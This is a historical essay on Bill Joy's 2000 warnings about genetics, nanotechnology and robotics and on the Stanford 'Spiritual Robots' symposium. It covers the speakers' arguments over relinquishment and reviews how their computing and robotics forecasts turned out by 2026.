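# Bill Joy's warnings at the 2000 Stanford "Spiritual Robots" symposium

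## What Joy argued before the symposium, 1998 to March 2000

On the afternoon of 1 April 2000, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a free public symposium at Stanford University on the question "Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?" The announcement, which Zero Powers (2000) reposted under that title, listed four main speakers: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist John Holland, and Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. People remember Joy's part because he wanted scientists to give up some of the research under discussion. Moravec, who spoke after him, called the chances of that "essentially zero" in a talk published under the same title as the symposium.

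### From a hotel bar to *Wired*

Joy came to the subject as an engineer. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the mid-1970s, he began sending out software he had written for small computers, including the text editor vi, which grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. So many people wanted the software that he never finished his doctorate. In the early 1980s he joined the other founders of Sun, where he helped design three microprocessor architectures and worked on the Java programming language. He had also co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. Markoff (2000) pointed out in a news report on the essay that earlier warnings about runaway technology had mostly come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy was neither, and that same month he had a cheerful cover article about computing in *Fortune*.

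In his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy traced his unease to a day in autumn 1998. He and Kurzweil had spoken at Telecosm, a technology conference run by the writer George Gilder at Lake Tahoe. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from a session Joy had missed. Dembski (2021), in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, recalls moderating that session. Kurzweil held that technical progress would speed up and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy never settles whether robots can be conscious, and most of his essay's argument does not depend on the answer, because machines can crowd people out either way.

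Joy was alarmed to hear from someone with Kurzweil's record that intelligent robots were close. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a forthcoming book about humans gaining near immortality by joining with their technology. In a panel discussion printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil recalled that critics had faulted his first book for neglecting the dangers of technology, so he wrote about them in this one, and Joy picked up on those parts. Kurzweil remembered Joy's essay appearing about eight months later, but the gap was closer to a year and a half.

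The passage that troubled Joy most was a long quotation headed "The New Luddite Challenge". It supposes that computer scientists have built machines able to do everything better than people can, and considers two outcomes. In the first, the machines make their own decisions. People let them decide more and more because the results are better, without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it, until society is too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, control stays with a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everybody else. A humane one might lower the birth rate until the masses died out, or keep them fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, but no freer than domestic animals.

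Kurzweil's reader learns only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote this passage. It comes from *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), the manifesto he signed "FC" and sent to two newspapers with a threat to kill again unless one printed it. The *Washington Post* printed it on 19 September 1995, after the Attorney General and the director of the FBI recommended publication.

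Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy thought he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and "criminally insane", but he also "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He took to handing friends the book, letting them read the quotation before they knew who wrote it, and watching their reaction when they found out. Joy saw in the passage an old engineering lesson, that changes to a complex system cascade in ways nobody predicts. His examples were bacteria that had become resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes that had become resistant to DDT.

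Joy found similar ideas in Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, which placental mammals from the north almost wiped out within a few thousand years of a land bridge forming. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until biological humans could not afford to live. Governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output. Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, about these passages. Hillis told him the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

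Joy spent six months on the essay, according to a *Washington Post* report by Joel Garreau, reprinted in *Are we awake yet?* (Atlee, 2000). The April issue of *Wired* went on sale on 13 March 2000, less than three weeks before the Stanford meeting, and the essay was due online the next day. Joy told Garreau that he meant the essay to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible.

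### The argument of the essay

Kaczynski and Moravec describe machines that displace people. Much of Joy's own argument is instead about the harm a few people could do with the new technologies, on purpose or by accident.

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics under the initials GNR, because the products of all three might copy themselves. A bomb, he wrote, "is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". He had worked on computer networks for 25 years. Messages can also multiply out of control on a network, but at worst they disable a machine or bring the network down. An organism or tiny machine that multiplies in the physical world does physical damage, and Joy told Garreau that recalling it would be as hard as eradicating every mosquito.

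Joy argued that GNR technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, raw materials that were effectively unavailable and information that governments guarded closely, while biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. He called the new danger knowledge-enabled mass destruction, and thought it would give small groups and "extreme individuals" a power that only states had held. His model was *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, maddened by the murder of his family, builds and releases a disease that kills selectively. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

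In nanotechnology, Joy feared the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that would build products, possibly including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules. He took the idea from Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* had appealed to him in the 1980s with its promise of cheap goods and cured diseases. Drexler had also described tough, self-replicating artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a scenario nanotechnologists call gray goo. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start it.

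Of the three technologies, genetics best supports the argument. Knowledge comes closest to being enough there because living cells already do the copying. In 2000, assemblers existed only in theory. A robot that built other robots would need computer chips, and chip factories are very large and conspicuous.

Joy argued that the profit motive would keep anyone from stopping in time. Governments had developed the weapons of the 20th century in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing GNR for sale. Each advance was sensible taken singly, and "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers." He cited the Manhattan Project, which began out of fear that Hitler would get the atomic bomb first but continued after Germany's defeat, mainly, Joy thought, because of the momentum it had built up. If even a wartime project with a definite enemy could continue after its original reason was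 gone, he saw little hope that competing companies would restrain themselves. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave Markoff the standard objection that people have always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, usually claiming that the next generation of it is the really scary one. That is a fair reason to distrust such predictions, but it doesn't address Joy's specific claim that copying and cheap access set GNR apart from earlier technologies.

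Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger before turning to the one he favoured. The first was to leave Earth, but he objected that most people would stay behind and that the danger might well follow those who left. The second was Drexler's proposal for a defence that would work like an immune system for the biosphere, using nanomachines to hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a shield could itself attack the biosphere, as in an autoimmune disease. He recalled the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan-era plan for a missile shield, which the writer Arthur C. Clarke had dismissed as nonsense on a national scale.

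Joy wrote only that "similar difficulties" applied to robotics and genetic engineering, that the technologies were too powerful to defend against in the time available, and that the side effects of trying would be at least as dangerous. This is the least developed part of the essay, but his conclusion depends heavily on it because he argued by ruling out the other options. If vaccines or some other defence against an engineered disease could work tolerably well, giving up the research would no longer be "the only realistic alternative".

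### The dates Joy gave

The essay contains five forecasts with dates attached. Joy hedged all of them, and the hedges matter for judging them later.

| What Joy expected | When | How he put it |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics matures and becomes "enormously lucrative" | Within the decade | "should" |
| The breakthrough that makes assemblers possible | Within 20 years | "quite likely" |
| Computing advances at the pace of Moore's law or faster | For another 30 years | "should be able to" |
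| Machines, in quantity, a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 | By 2030 | "likely" |
| An intelligent robot | By 2030 | computing advances "seem to make it possible" |

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people in 2000 used the name loosely for the growth of computing power in general. Joy's figure of a millionfold increase in 30 years depends on the loose meaning, because it requires about twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. Doubling every two years would give fifteen doublings, an increase of roughly 33,000 times.

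Until 1999, Joy expected chips to run into physical limits around 2010. He changed his mind that summer, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. The news also revived his fear of assemblers, machines that would pick up molecules and build with them. Earlier conversations with physicists had ended that fear. Molecular circuits are very different from assemblers, and Joy linked them mostly on financial grounds, arguing that profits from the circuits would draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology.

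Joy's case for the robot has a similar gap, because he inferred an intelligent machine from enough computing power and said little about the programs it would run. Yet in the same essay he described software as fragile and admitted that he had never felt he was designing anything intelligent. He thought it was "only a small step" from an intelligent machine to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

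Joy had been less specific about dates six months earlier. On 2 October 1999 he spoke at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when he was inducted as a member. The Academy held back the text because of his agreement with *Wired* and later printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). Joy already forecast a millionfold gain in hardware by 2029, but on machine intelligence he said only that "within the next century" we may well create artificial intelligences that exceed our own. This is compatible with his later statement about an intelligent robot by 2030, since 2030 falls within the century and such a robot need not surpass us. Still, it is relevant to judging the 2030 forecast that Joy had recently allowed until about 2100 for the stronger claim that machines would exceed human intelligence.

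### Whose odds of extinction?

Joy cited two estimates of the risk of human extinction but gave none of his own. He wrote that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30 percent or more, and that Kurzweil believed we had "a better than even chance of making it through", though Kurzweil conceded that people always accused him of optimism.

Joy left out the period that Leslie's figure covers. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a 1996 review of Leslie's book in Times Higher Education, quotes him as putting humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Spread evenly over 500 years, a 30 percent risk comes to about 7 percent a century, though Leslie did not claim that the risk was even. Readers who see the figure in Joy's essay, among many dates around 2030, will think the danger is much more urgent.

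The figure also depends a good deal on a philosophical argument. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, said that he first guessed 5 percent for the same five centuries, then moved to 40 percent because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter devised. Roughly a tenth of all the people ever born are alive now, so our place in human history would be ordinary if humanity died out soon but extraordinarily early if it lasted for millions of years. According to the argument, we should hesitate to think ourselves so exceptional, and should therefore raise whatever probability we had given to an early end. Joy called the argument controversial in his Academy talk and described it in a footnote to the essay. Leslie also thought that gray goo was probably two or three centuries off, whereas Joy expected the breakthrough to assemblers within 20 years.

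### What relinquishment would have required

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not oppose technology in general, and he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. He did not list specific experiments or fields to shut down.

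Joy's precedent for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon the development of biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. The country had understood that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them. Joy regarded the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as relinquishment written into law, and hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would help make relinquishment a habit. He knew the record was mixed. The Baruch Plan, which grew out of a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency, had failed at the United Nations in 1946, and the US Senate had just rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

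Joy wanted inspections for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) modeled on biological arms control, "but on an unprecedented scale", that would also cover company laboratories and computer networks. Companies would need new protection for their intellectual property before they would allow inspections. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations, even if they suffered for it. In proposing the code, Joy was taking up a call from Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction.

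Joy conceded that the main difficulty would be verifying that people had stopped a forbidden activity, which is harder the more the activity resembles a permitted one. Military nuclear work was reasonably separable from civilian work, and inspectors could look for physical evidence, since bomb tests are hard to hide and radioactivity is easy to measure. GNR has no such separation between forbidden and permitted work. A laboratory that alters a virus to make a vaccine may have the same equipment, and employ people with the same skills, as one that alters a virus to make a plague. An inspector would have to establish the purpose of the work by reading designs, records and correspondence. Joy expected strong resistance to this, since companies keep such material secret and individuals regard it as private.

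Joy left another problem unresolved. If a few people could do harm with knowledge alone, without a large facility, inspecting companies would miss many of the people he feared most, and an oath would bind only those who took it. He wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied and cannot be taken back once released. Relinquishment therefore had to come before the dangerous knowledge existed, which is why Joy insisted that the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching".

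In interviews that month, Joy was less sure of the remedy than of the danger. He told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world, and that survival was possible but "not a given". In the report that Atlee reprinted, Garreau asked Joy how he personally would stop the process. Joy began to talk about Sun's struggle to be an ethical innovator, then gave up. "We are tool builders," he said. "I'm trailing off here."

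## What was said at Stanford on 1 April 2000

The symposium ran from 1:00 to 5:30 p.m. on a Saturday, with the last third set aside for audience participation. One attendee, whose account the Ceptual Institute (2000) published, put the overflow crowd at 700 to 800. The four panel members who joined the four main speakers were Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher; John Koza, who invented genetic programming, a method of evolving computer programs by variation and selection; Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*; and Frank Drake, the radio astronomer who headed the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilisations.

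Hofstadter admitted at the start that he had stacked the panel by inviting nobody who denied that machines could think. He did not want another debate about whether a computer can be conscious. Searle, whose argument with Kurzweil had first made Joy uneasy, would have been out of place. The speakers' agreement that thinking machines are possible is therefore no evidence of what scientists in general believed.

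Hofstadter also told the audience that he would have preferred a different question. Ken Clements, an attendee quoted in More's *Re: Hofstadter Symposium (and ExI follow-up)* (2000), remembered it as "Who will be we in 2100?" The Ceptual Institute's attendee remembered the year as '93, for the rhyme. Hofstadter was asking whether our successors would still count as us if they were machines.

The audience tended to side against Joy. In *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, Engelbart (2000) forwarded a notice from Christine Peterson, who ran the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology. She told supporters that Foresight's Merkle would speak, warned that Joy's recent views might make things "a bit heated", and asked them to help keep the tone friendly.

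Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, put recordings of the talks on its webcast site in instalments that June, and the Stanford Channel sold videotapes, according to *14.0069 spiritual robots replace us?* (Tripathi, 2000), a message to a mailing list for humanities scholars. Moravec's and Kelly's talks also exist as transcripts. The accounts of Joy's talk come from people in the audience, several of whom wrote to the mailing list of the extropians, enthusiasts for improving human beings through technology. Their memories may not be fully reliable. For example, the Ceptual Institute's attendee recalled Moravec saying that computers ran at 10 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and had to reach 1,000, but in the transcript Moravec says they had already reached 1,000.

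### How soon?

Kurzweil argued mainly from hardware, saying that computing speed was growing exponentially and that the rate of growth was itself rising. He expected researchers to work out how intelligence operates by studying the brain in detail and copying what they found. Fast chips need programs, so his argument also depended heavily on his claim that something like Moore's law applies to software. One listener, who had been eager to hear the reasoning behind this claim, reported that when Holland asked about it, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Such tools help programmers write what they already understand, so they are weak evidence that anyone would soon know how to program a mind.

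Hofstadter passed to Joy, who knew operating systems, the question of whether software was good enough for machine intelligence. Davis (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, paraphrased Joy's answer as "A bigger pile of the same crap" and took it as a dig at Microsoft. The crowd howled. Although the answer was a joke, it agrees with what Joy had written about software in *Wired*.

Moravec proposed a route that did not depend on copying the brain. In the transcript published by organism.earth, he begins with the failures of earlier commercial robots. Factory vehicles of the 1960s followed signals from buried wires, and those of the 1980s steered by markers on the walls or by programs written for one route. A specialist had to install each machine, so few companies bought them. Robotic cleaners failed for the same reason, since it cost less to pay somebody the minimum wage to push the machine.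 His remedy was a robot that could make its own map. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, an early research robot, took about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room while tracking about thirty objects. By 2000, research robots with two-dimensional maps could run along corridors for about a day before getting lost or stuck. Moravec estimated that three-dimensional maps would extend this to months, probably good enough for a first range of products.

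A computer of 1,000 MIPS could make such a map about once a second, and Moravec ranked it with the brain of a guppy. He based this on how much computing the most efficient code needs to do the work of a few hundred neurons, such as finding an edge in an image. Anyone who simulated the neurons themselves, as Kurzweil might, would need a faster computer to match a guppy. Moravec's animal scale therefore depends on programmers being able to find efficient code for everything a brain does, including the parts nobody yet understood.

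He then gave a timetable, in which the sales of each machine would pay for the development of the next.

| Machine | When | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial vehicles with three-dimensional maps | Within five years | Learn new routes from ordinary factory workers; hundreds of thousands in use |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Before 2010 | Map the house, choose its own hours, recharge and empty itself at a dock |
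| First universal robot, on a par with a lizard | "maybe as soon as 2010" | Do different simple chores by loading different programs |
| Second generation, on a par with a mouse | Perhaps ten years later | Adjust its actions through reward and punishment |
| Third generation | No separate date | Rehearse actions in a simulated world, imitate, hold simple conversations about the household |
| Fourth generation | No separate date | Reason abstractly and test its plans in the simulation |

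Moravec said the vacuum cleaner's owner would take it out of the box, turn it on, leave it alone 99 percent of the time and empty the dock about once a month. Utility robots with arms would follow, to fetch things and scrub toilets. He was vaguer about when the sequence would end. He called the first universal robot the beginning of an evolution lasting thirty or even forty years, but did not make clear whether to count from 2000 or from the robot's arrival in 2010. The fourth generation could therefore come between 2030 and 2050, or in 2040 if each generation took ten years.

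Holland did not accept these timetables. He said that software had not followed Moore's law, and that computing speed alone was not enough for Go, a board game with far too many possible positions to search. He thought that predictions thirty years ahead fail without a strong theory behind them, and that science understood intelligence only very slightly. He compared the field to fusion power, which everybody wanted but which had still not arrived after five decades and billions of dollars because, in his view, the theory was not good enough.

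The comparison is a fair argument against the idea that money and a clear goal are enough, but a less convincing argument that theory has to come first. People have often built things that worked before they could explain them. Holland's own best-known invention, the genetic algorithm, finds solutions by variation and selection without its user knowing in advance what they will look like.

Koza had spent years on a method of that kind, and he was not encouraged by how much computation it needed. According to the listener who had noted Kurzweil's remark about tools, Koza said that evolving a program to imitate a tiny piece of human perception or thought, worth perhaps one second of brain activity, took about 10^15 operations. The listener admitted to being fuzzy on the details, so the number is only a rough guide to what Koza said. A machine doing a billion operations a second, roughly Moravec's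 1,000 MIPS, would need eleven or twelve days to do that many.

Billy Brown, quoted by Bradbury (2000), in *RE: Hofstadter Symposium*, soon replied to the figure on the extropians' list. He pointed out that a computer able to do 10^15 operations per second was already under construction for about $100 million. Brown thought that in a decade or so such machines would cost about $1 million, which AI researchers could afford. Kurzweil gave a better answer at the symposium itself. Once a program has learned to do something, as his speech recognition software had, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, so the 10^15 operations of the search are needed only once. Koza could still say that a mind has a great many abilities, that each requires its own search, and that the harder ones may take far more computation than his tiny examples.

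A question to Kurzweil and Moravec brought out what divided the two sides. They were asked whether, if people a hundred years from now knew how to make an intelligent machine, their program could run on a computer of 2000. Both men seemed to say no, because the computer would lack the storage and speed. Storage is a real limit, but a slow processor should only make the program slow. If the program could run at all, then researchers in 2000 mostly lacked knowledge, as Holland believed, and no one could predict from rising chip speeds when they would get it. Someone in the audience cited a walking machine controlled by just twelve transistors, when walking had proved extremely hard for robots with powerful digital computers. Moravec replied that digital computers built at the molecular scale would probably be cheaper anyway, which addressed cost, although the example was about finding the right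 design.

Only Kelly set out to answer the question in the symposium's title, and his answer was "no way". In the transcript, *Spiritual Robots*, Kelly (2000) took the title word by word. He counted about 400 human generations since the first cities and only four more to 2100, to show how abrupt the change would be. His main argument was about the word "replace". He said that new species rarely displace old ones but fit in among them, and that most extinctions come from comets or internal troubles. He thought machine minds would likewise be specialists. He held up a pocket calculator, which was better at arithmetic than anyone in the room and threatened nobody, and predicted a million or two million other kinds of mind, each with its own place.

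The South American marsupials in Moravec's book are an awkward counterexample. Rarity is also limited comfort, since humanity would need to be replaced only once. Kelly himself expected technology to aim at everything people do and said that humans would have many competitors. A million specialized machines could leave people with nothing to sell just as surely as one superior robot could. Kelly replied that people would then do anything they wanted, but that is true only if somebody goes on feeding and housing them, which the passages by Kaczynski and Moravec had put in doubt. Kelly's later written version of the talk adds the reassurance that robots may come to value humans as humans value other creatures, an argument that does not appear in the transcript.

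Drake's talk had little to do with the dispute. He explained that searches for alien signals would need to be about a thousand times more capable to monitor the whole sky.

### Whether to stop

Joy spoke after Kurzweil. According to the listener who reported Koza's figure, his argument was mainly about disease. Joy said it would become easy to engineer extremely virulent pathogens in a basement, and that only a few of the world's millions of disturbed or malicious people would need to do it. He reminded the audience of sieges in which armies catapulted plague victims over city walls, and of doctors who could do nothing. The Ceptual Institute's attendee described a different emphasis, on machines with no values to restrain them and on swarms of self-copying devices. Joy also read out a letter of Einstein's about the dangers of atomic energy. Jones (2000), in *Re: Event on April 1*, was not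 persuaded by Joy but thought the talk might have convinced more people than the *Wired* article had.

Joy again proposed relinquishment with few details. He pointed to arms control treaties and their inspections as the right direction. He also mentioned, once, making companies strictly liable for the harm their technologies cause. Liability addresses the commercial side of his worry by giving companies a financial reason to avoid causing damage, but it would not deter a solitary killer.

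The listener who described the basement pathogens also believed that Joy had put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. This is one person's recollection, and Joy gave no estimate of his own in the essay. He did cite Leslie's 30 percent risk of extinction and Kurzweil's slightly better than even odds of survival, which are close to the listener's range. Joy may well have repeated both estimates at Stanford, and the listener may well have mistaken them for Joy's own.

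In reply to Joy, Moravec supposed that Alfred Nobel must have had the same worry about dynamite. Knowledge of how to make it had spread everywhere through books and word of mouth, and anyone could build a fertiliser bomb, yet the result was isolated incidents, which society had learned to counter. He likened this to the immune system, which living things evolved only after other organisms had begun to eat them. If somebody released an engineered disease, he said, there might be "considerable damage", but the world would then mobilise a thousand times as many people as had created it. Nature was already producing dangerous new viruses, and accumulated knowledge allowed medicine to deal with them in ways that did not exist at the time of the plagues.

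The dynamite comparison fails on the point Joy cared about most, because a disease, unlike dynamite, copies itself. The immune system is a better comparison, but a less comforting one than Moravec intended, because bodies acquired their defences over vast numbers of generations in which the undefended died. Having a thousand researchers for every attacker is a real advantage only if they can find a treatment and get it to people in time. Moravec's remark about accumulated knowledge is much stronger. The research needed to design a plague overlaps with the research needed to cure it, so relinquishing the first might mean relinquishing the second, and natural diseases would still continue.

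Moravec also suggested that nanotechnology might cancel out biotechnology, and that robotics could evade both, since a person who had become a machine could not catch a disease. This made Hofstadter's preferred question matter in practice. Escaping into a machine counts as survival only if a person is a pattern that can move from one material to another; otherwise the machine replaces the person. Either Kurzweil or Moravec compared such a pattern that afternoon to a river, which keeps its shape while the water changes.

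Moravec put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero" for two reasons. The work needs no special materials and can be done on a small scale, as Joy had said, and competition rewards every small improvement. He recalled the slogan "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate" from the late 1980s, when American manufacturers were losing to Japanese ones. This is a persuasive account of why companies will not hold back on their own, and Joy largely agreed with it. But Moravec had also said that the first engineered diseases would most likely come from a well-funded military laboratory. Governments can negotiate over military laboratories and inspect them. If he was right about where the danger would first appear, a treaty covering such weapons had a better than "essentially zero" chance of doing some good.

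Kelly thought it was a mistake to want full control. He took up Moravec's description of robots as our "mind children" and compared making them to raising a teenager. Parents worry, but they have to let go, and the best they can do is train the child to be a good citizen. He said that the more powerful a technology is, the less its makers can control it. This may be sensible advice about a machine that can learn how to behave, but it doesn't apply to viruses, which can't be trained and were apparently Joy's main example.

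Merkle sat next to Joy for most of the day and clashed with him several times. He wanted research to go ahead quickly because somebody with a different view of the world might otherwise develop the technology first. His technical answer to the fear of runaway nanomachines was the broadcast architecture. A living cell carries a full set of instructions for making another cell, but a machine of Merkle's design would depend on instructions sent from outside. One that escaped would receive none and could not copy itself. Merkle argued that leaving out the instructions would also make the machines cheaper, which might lead companies to choose the safe design without anyone forcing them to. When he asked who had heard of the idea, almost nobody raised a hand.

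The broadcast architecture answers Joy's fear that a laboratory accident could start gray goo, but it is much weaker against malice. One listener pointed out that machines which obey broadcast instructions could also receive bad ones. The listener also doubted that broadcasting would save much, because storing instructions on board might require very few resources. Someone who wants a weapon that spreads can choose not to use the architecture. The design also does not address engineered diseases, which carry their own instructions.

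Merkle also called for research into whether nanotechnology would favour attack or defence. Joy responded with a question about biological weapons that Merkle could not answer. The Ceptual Institute's attendee recalled it differently, with Joy asking whether nanotechnology itself was "mainly offensive or defensive" and Merkle avoiding a reply. In either version, Joy had found a weakness in the proposal, because learning which side a technology favours may require developing it a long way. If it favoured attack, the knowledge would already exist, and Joy's argument was that nobody can take such knowledge back. Merkle could fairly have replied that a society that refuses to do the research will be unprepared if somebody else does it.

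The audience sided with Merkle. Davis thought that people forgot Joy's message the moment he stopped speaking, and that Joy seemed dejected for much of the discussion. Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all hardware and software development because it might harm the world, and everyone except Joy laughed. About half an hour later, just before the end, Kurzweil paid tribute to Joy and conceded that pursuing every line of research at full speed was probably naive, and that some caution was wise. He did not say which research should wait or who should decide. When the meeting broke up, people crowded around Joy in the hallway for most of an hour.

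## How the forecasts about computers, machine intelligence and robots turned out

The speakers who expected fast progress predicted the future of computers and machine intelligence well but that of robots badly. The sceptics were right about some details but mostly wrong about the pace of progress.

| Speaker | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, by 2030 | Roughly on course; already there for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses |
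| Joy | Molecular electronics matures and makes a lot of money within the decade | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | Something like Moore's law applies to software | Right for machine learning, unproven for other software |
| Holland | Speed alone will not master Go | Right |
| Holland | Little progress without much better theory | Mostly wrong |
| Kurzweil | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Done in short tests; the longer test he bet on is still open |
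| Joy | An intelligent robot is possible by 2030 | Open: the intelligence is well ahead of the robot |
| Kelly | Machine minds will be specialists | Mostly wrong so far |
| Moravec | Vacuum cleaner that maps the house and empties itself, before 2010 | About eight years late |
| Moravec | Universal robot, "maybe as soon as 2010" | At least fifteen years late |

### Computing power

At Joy's pace of one doubling every 18 months, computers should be about 215,000 times as powerful in December 2026 as they were in 2000. Moravec estimated that a computer in 2000 ran at 1,000 MIPS, or a billion instructions a second, so one should now run at about 215 trillion.

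The table compares that target with a desktop processor and two chips from NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI. The GeForce RTX 5090 is a consumer graphics card, and the Rubin is a data-centre accelerator.

| Machine | Operations per second | Multiple of 1,000 MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen-core AMD desktop processor, compressing and unpacking files | 160 to 200 billion | 160 to 200 |
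| RTX 5090, 32-bit numbers | 105 trillion | 105,000 |
| RTX 5090, 16-bit numbers | 210 trillion | 210,000 |
| Rubin, 32-bit numbers | 130 trillion | 130,000 |
| Rubin, 16-bit numbers | 4,000 trillion | 4 million |
| Rubin, 4-bit numbers | 50,000 trillion | 50 million |

The units do not match exactly. An instruction in 2000 might fetch a number, compare two numbers or jump to another part of the program, while the figures for the NVIDIA chips count only arithmetic, at a peak rate that real programs seldom reach. They also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, although the chip does both in one instruction, so the RTX 5090's 32-bit figure would be half as large if it counted instructions. Rubin's 4-bit figure is for numbers that can take only sixteen values, and it assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros. Moravec's starting point of 1,000 MIPS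 is also low, since the faster personal computers of 1999 and 2000 already ran at two or three times that speed on a common test.

Joy wrote of "machines, in quantity" without specifying personal computers, so the accelerators count. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that Rubin systems were ramping into full production. With 32-bit numbers, Rubin is about a year behind Joy's schedule, and with 16-bit numbers it passed the millionfold mark four years early. The ordinary processor is behind his forecast by a factor of a thousand. Joy was right about work that divides into thousands of identical sums, as neural networks require, but wrong about programs that have to proceed one step at a time.

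He was also wrong to expect the gain from molecular electronics. His earlier view that chips would run into limits around 2010 was more accurate. Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) dates the trouble to 2005, when engineers could no longer raise clock speeds without chips drawing too much power. By 2012, according to TechInsights' *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3*, the cost of a transistor was falling more slowly than Moore had predicted, and gains in density slowed a few years later. Designers turned to parallel chips instead. The RTX 5090 runs at 2.4 gigahertz, only about twice the clock speed of a fast processor of 2000, but it has 21,760 arithmetic units working in parallel. Its chip has 92 billion silicon transistors and no molecular circuits.

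Kurzweil had added that the rate of growth was itself rising. In 1997 the evidence seemed to support him. Moravec (1998) reported in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the doubling time of computing power had fallen from two years to one. Between 2000 and 2025, growth stayed exponential but did not speed up. Yearly doubling from 2000 would have made a graphics card of early 2025 nearly 30 million times as fast as Moravec's 1,000 MIPS. The RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025, was 105,000 times as fast at 32-bit arithmetic, which amounts to a doubling every 18 months.

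Moravec's own hardware forecast turned out well. He estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 trillion operations a second, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998) he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he narrowed this to a $1,000 computer by about 2030. According to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs*, the RTX 5090 cost $1,999 at launch, and the RTX 5080, which is about half as fast, cost $999. The speed Moravec forecast was therefore available about five years early, at twice his price.

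The figure of 100 trillion for a brain is uncertain. In a 2004 note, Moravec openly described how he arrived at it. His estimate in 1974 was one trillion. In the 1980s he worked from the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons and got ten trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume and got 100 trillion. Because the estimate grew a hundredfold in 25 years, it cannot be used to predict when a machine will think.

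### Software

Holland and Kurzweil were continuing an old argument. Moravec recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. McCarthy joked that it was short two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Researchers can now measure one kind of software progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives three estimates for language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed at a fourfold gain each year, which is a halving every six months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a threefold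 gain each year, or a halving every seven and a half months. All three rates are more than twice as fast as Joy's 18 months for hardware.

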